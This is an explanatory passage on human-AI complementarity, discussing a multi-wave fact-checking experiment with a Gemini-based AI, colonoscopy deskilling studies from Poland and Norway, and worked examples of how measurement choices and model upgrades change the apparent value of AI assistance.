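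An AI built on Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. For each sentence, it listed the factual claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The team ran the AI 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between runs as the AI's confidence.

### Fact-checkers who improved

In the first wave, 475 people working without AI were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the participants. When the team used the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, accuracy reached 89.3%, a complementarity gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone. A similar rule added almost nothing to accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study, because their AI had low confidence on questions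 that people also found hard.

The second wave tested nine forms of assistance, each on a separate group of about 70 people. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the ten groups. The last figure in the bottom row can be calculated from the other two.

| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
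| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Quotations without a verdict were the only form of assistance that significantly raised accuracy on these sentences. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused many errors when it was wrong.

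The team then repeated the quotation condition with more people, and ran the third wave some time later. The AI stayed the same throughout.

| | Earlier waves | Third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals without AI | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted majority votes on the 280 sentences | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| AI, with majority votes of people who saw quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |

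By the third wave, quotations gave no significant benefit (p = 0.647). Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

Dividing the sentences between the AI and unassisted people still beat using either alone, and the margin over the AI grew from 1.6 to 2.6 points. The researchers conclude that complementarity is a "moving target", but that description fits the assistance better. They had originally chosen the 62% threshold using the same data they tested it on, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. In the third wave they applied that threshold to new human judgements, which is a somewhat better test, although the sentences and the AI's answers were the same.

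The earlier formulas would predict this change in the value of assistance. Suppose a user follows the AI in 50% of cases where only the AI is right and 35% of cases where only the AI is wrong, and that the user's and AI's errors are independent. If the AI is right 60.5% of the time, a user who scores 67.3% alone gains about 0.6 percentage points from the advice. A user with the same reliance pattern who scores 74.1% alone loses about 2.4 points, much as the 85% user lost accuracy in the earlier example.

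However, quotations may still have helped in the third wave. They raised the log odds of a right answer by 0.31 in the second wave and by an estimated 0.08 in the third, but the later estimate's 95% interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.44, which includes the earlier figure. The two estimates also cover slightly different sets of sentences, and the later one uses majority votes. There is stronger evidence that showing everything does harm.

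### Did the fact-checkers learn?

The rise from 75.1% to 82.7% may not mean that individuals improved. The participants came from the same pool, but the researchers do not report how each person's score changed. Suppose half of a pool is right 65% of the time and the other half 85%, for an average of 75%. If members of the weaker half leave until the stronger half makes up 90% of the pool, the average rises to 83% even if no one improves.

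The paper reports that participants had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks as well as this one. In the third wave, people could also take part in more than one condition, so some "unassisted" participants may have learned useful methods from watching the AI. They are unlikely to have remembered many of its answers, because the analysis used at most 28 judgements per person in each condition, out of 1,918 sentences.

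The size of the improvement is uncertain too. The paper gives two figures for the accuracy of majority votes in the first wave, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix. The third-wave figure was 85.8%. If the appendix is right, majority votes improved by only about one percentage point. The number of votes per sentence also differed between waves.

Employers have reason to care which explanation is right. If practice caused the improvement, assistance that helps new staff may need to change as they gain experience. If weaker people left, the same assistance might keep helping anyone still weak at the task, however long they have been doing it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by inviting everyone from the first wave back, comparing each person's new scores with their earlier ones, and testing a group of newcomers at the same time.

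### Unassisted skill after using AI

People can also become worse at a task after using AI, which researchers call deskilling. Heydari describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface performed better while they had it, but worse than a control group once it was taken away. A tutoring interface that used the same model but added teacher-informed guidance largely avoided this loss. Designers therefore have some control over how well users later perform alone, even without changing the model.

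The best-known evidence from professional work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers could therefore compare unassisted colonoscopies before the AI arrived with unassisted ones afterwards:

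| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on.

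But other things changed between the two periods the researchers compared. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the second figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre after it introduced the AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients.

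Regression to the mean may partly explain why detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. It fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points there, while the published counts imply falls of only about 0.8 and 3.8 points at the other two. But regression cannot explain why the average of all four fell unless detection was unusually high overall in the first period.

Zhou's commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the patients later examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

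### Taking the AI away again

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they no longer had it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

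| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times their original odds (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69, which is below that interval. The Norwegian results therefore make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely among these doctors, at least for larger growths.

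The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. When tested without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 millimetres. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the doctors there may mainly have missed growths that the Norwegian trial would not have counted.

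Ordinary learning could also hide a loss of skill among the less experienced Norwegian doctors. Their third phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they might have improved more in that time if they had never used the AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues has the same weakness. The study found that detection without AI did not decline after doctors started using AI, but doctors can improve a lot in three years for other reasons.

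Pedersen and colleagues count six doctors who got worse between the first and third phases, five who got better and two who stayed the same. Chance could easily produce such a mixture. If a doctor has a true detection rate of 30% and does 100 examinations in each phase, chance alone will move the measured rate by more than 6.5 points between phases about a third of the time. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results are very uncertain.

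AI may also help beginners learn lasting skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

These colonoscopy studies can show how users' unassisted ability changes, but none measured complementarity, because that requires comparison with the AI working alone, and software that marks growths on a screen cannot perform a colonoscopy. If unassisted ability changes after months of use, the gain calculated from the same assisted performance will depend on whether the user's baseline was measured before or after the AI was introduced.

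### A gain that grows while the work gets worse

Heydari calls one consequence of this a measurement trap. Suppose an organisation tests its staff when they start using an AI and again later. The AI does not change, but the staff get worse at the task both with it and without it:

| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | 90 | 85 |
| Person alone | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
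| Augmentation | +10 | +15 |
| Complementarity | +10 | +10 |

People's performance with the AI has fallen by five points. Their performance without it has fallen more, so augmentation, the gain over unassisted work, has risen by half. A manager who looked only at augmentation would think that the AI had become more useful.

Complementarity does not rise in this example because the AI's own score limits how far the bar can fall. The bar is the person's 80 at the start and the AI's 75 later. Complementarity stays at 10 while the work deteriorates, so the manager gets no warning from it either. If the AI scored only 60 alone, the person would set the bar both times, and complementarity would also rise from 10 to 15.

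The Polish figures show the same pattern. After the centres introduced AI, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher with it than without it, but still 3.1 points below the earlier unassisted rate. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the figures illustrate how the first comparison could suggest a benefit even though detection had fallen, but they don't prove that this happened at these centres. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have affected randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, because doctors who regularly used AI may have performed worse in the unassisted group. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unassisted group had used AI before.

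The opposite happened in the fact-checking study. As people's unassisted accuracy rose, the benefit of quotations shrank, but the combined accuracy of the AI and unassisted people rose by one point. Someone who tracked only the benefit of assistance would have seen a decline, even though the system was working slightly better.

Publishing all the raw scores avoids this confusion, but it doesn't show how much skill people have lost by using the AI. As Heydari points out, a test without the AI shows what people can do now, not what they could have done if they had never used it. Suppose that staff without access to the AI would have improved from 80 to 84 through ordinary practice. Using the AI has then reduced its users' unassisted skill by 14 points, although their scores fell by only 10. Measuring that loss requires a control group that works without AI for the whole period.

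### When a better model replaces the old one

The fact-checking AI and the Norwegian software stayed the same throughout, so neither study shows what an upgrade does to the people who use it. The earlier formulas give some idea of what to expect. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time alone, follows the AI in 70% of cases where it alone is right and 20% where it alone is wrong, and makes errors that are independent of the AI's. If this reliance pattern stays fixed while the AI improves, the results are:

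| AI alone | User with AI | Bar to beat | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86.5% | 80% | +6.5 |
| 90% | 91.0% | 90% | +1.0 |
| 95% | 92.5% | 95% | −2.5 |

Each upgrade improves the user's work but reduces complementarity, the reverse of the measurement trap. An organisation that judged upgrades by complementarity would reject two improvements. By the last row, however, the organisation would do even better by letting the AI work alone, which is the path to automation in Amin and colleagues' model.

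The user could restore complementarity with the 95% AI by following it more than 83% of the time when it is right and they are wrong, without accepting any more of its mistakes. But the most they could gain has shrunk. A user who always knew which answer to believe would outperform the better of the two working alone by 15 percentage points with the first AI, but by only 4 with the 95% AI.

An upgrade can also make the user's work worse if the new model makes different mistakes. Suppose that a new model replaces the AI in the earlier example, where a user with 60% accuracy had learned to follow it only on routine cases:

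| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI alone | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| User with old AI | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| New AI alone | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| User with new AI, same habit | 70% | 60% | 65% |

The new AI is 15 points more accurate, but the user's score falls by 10 because they still ignore its advice on unusual cases, where it is best. Complementarity drops from +10 to −15. If the user learns to trust the new model on those cases too, their score will rise to 80%, which only matches the AI's. The experiments on learning suggest that the user could learn this quickly if they see the right answers, and perhaps not at all if they don't.

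These examples are invented. A real upgrade might remove some of a model's errors without adding new ones, and the user's old habits would then still work. Some experiments have compared stronger and weaker models on the same task. In Chang and colleagues' data, people with GPT-4o scored higher than people with Llama, but only the Llama group scored higher than its model did alone. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues likewise found the clearest complementarity with the weakest of their three AI systems. Both results fit the first table. But each experiment gave different models to different people, so no one had habits from an earlier version to unlearn.

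A new model would also affect a rule for dividing the work between people and AI. The combined scores imply that the majority vote of unassisted fact-checkers in the third wave was right on about 78% of the 280 low-confidence sentences. If a new AI reached 78% on those sentences, passing them to people would not improve accuracy. The new AI might have low confidence on a different set of sentences, but the team would have to test whether people did better on those and choose a new threshold. *Human-AI Complementarity* warns that such checks will become harder as AI improves, because they depend on experts who can supply the right answers.

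To measure the effect of an upgrade directly, researchers could let people use one model until their reliance settles, then switch a random half to its successor. Telling some of the switched users about the change, and giving some of them feedback on their answers, would show whether any loss came from old habits and how long it lasted. Researchers would also need to test everyone without AI before and after the switch, and test both models alone on the same cases.
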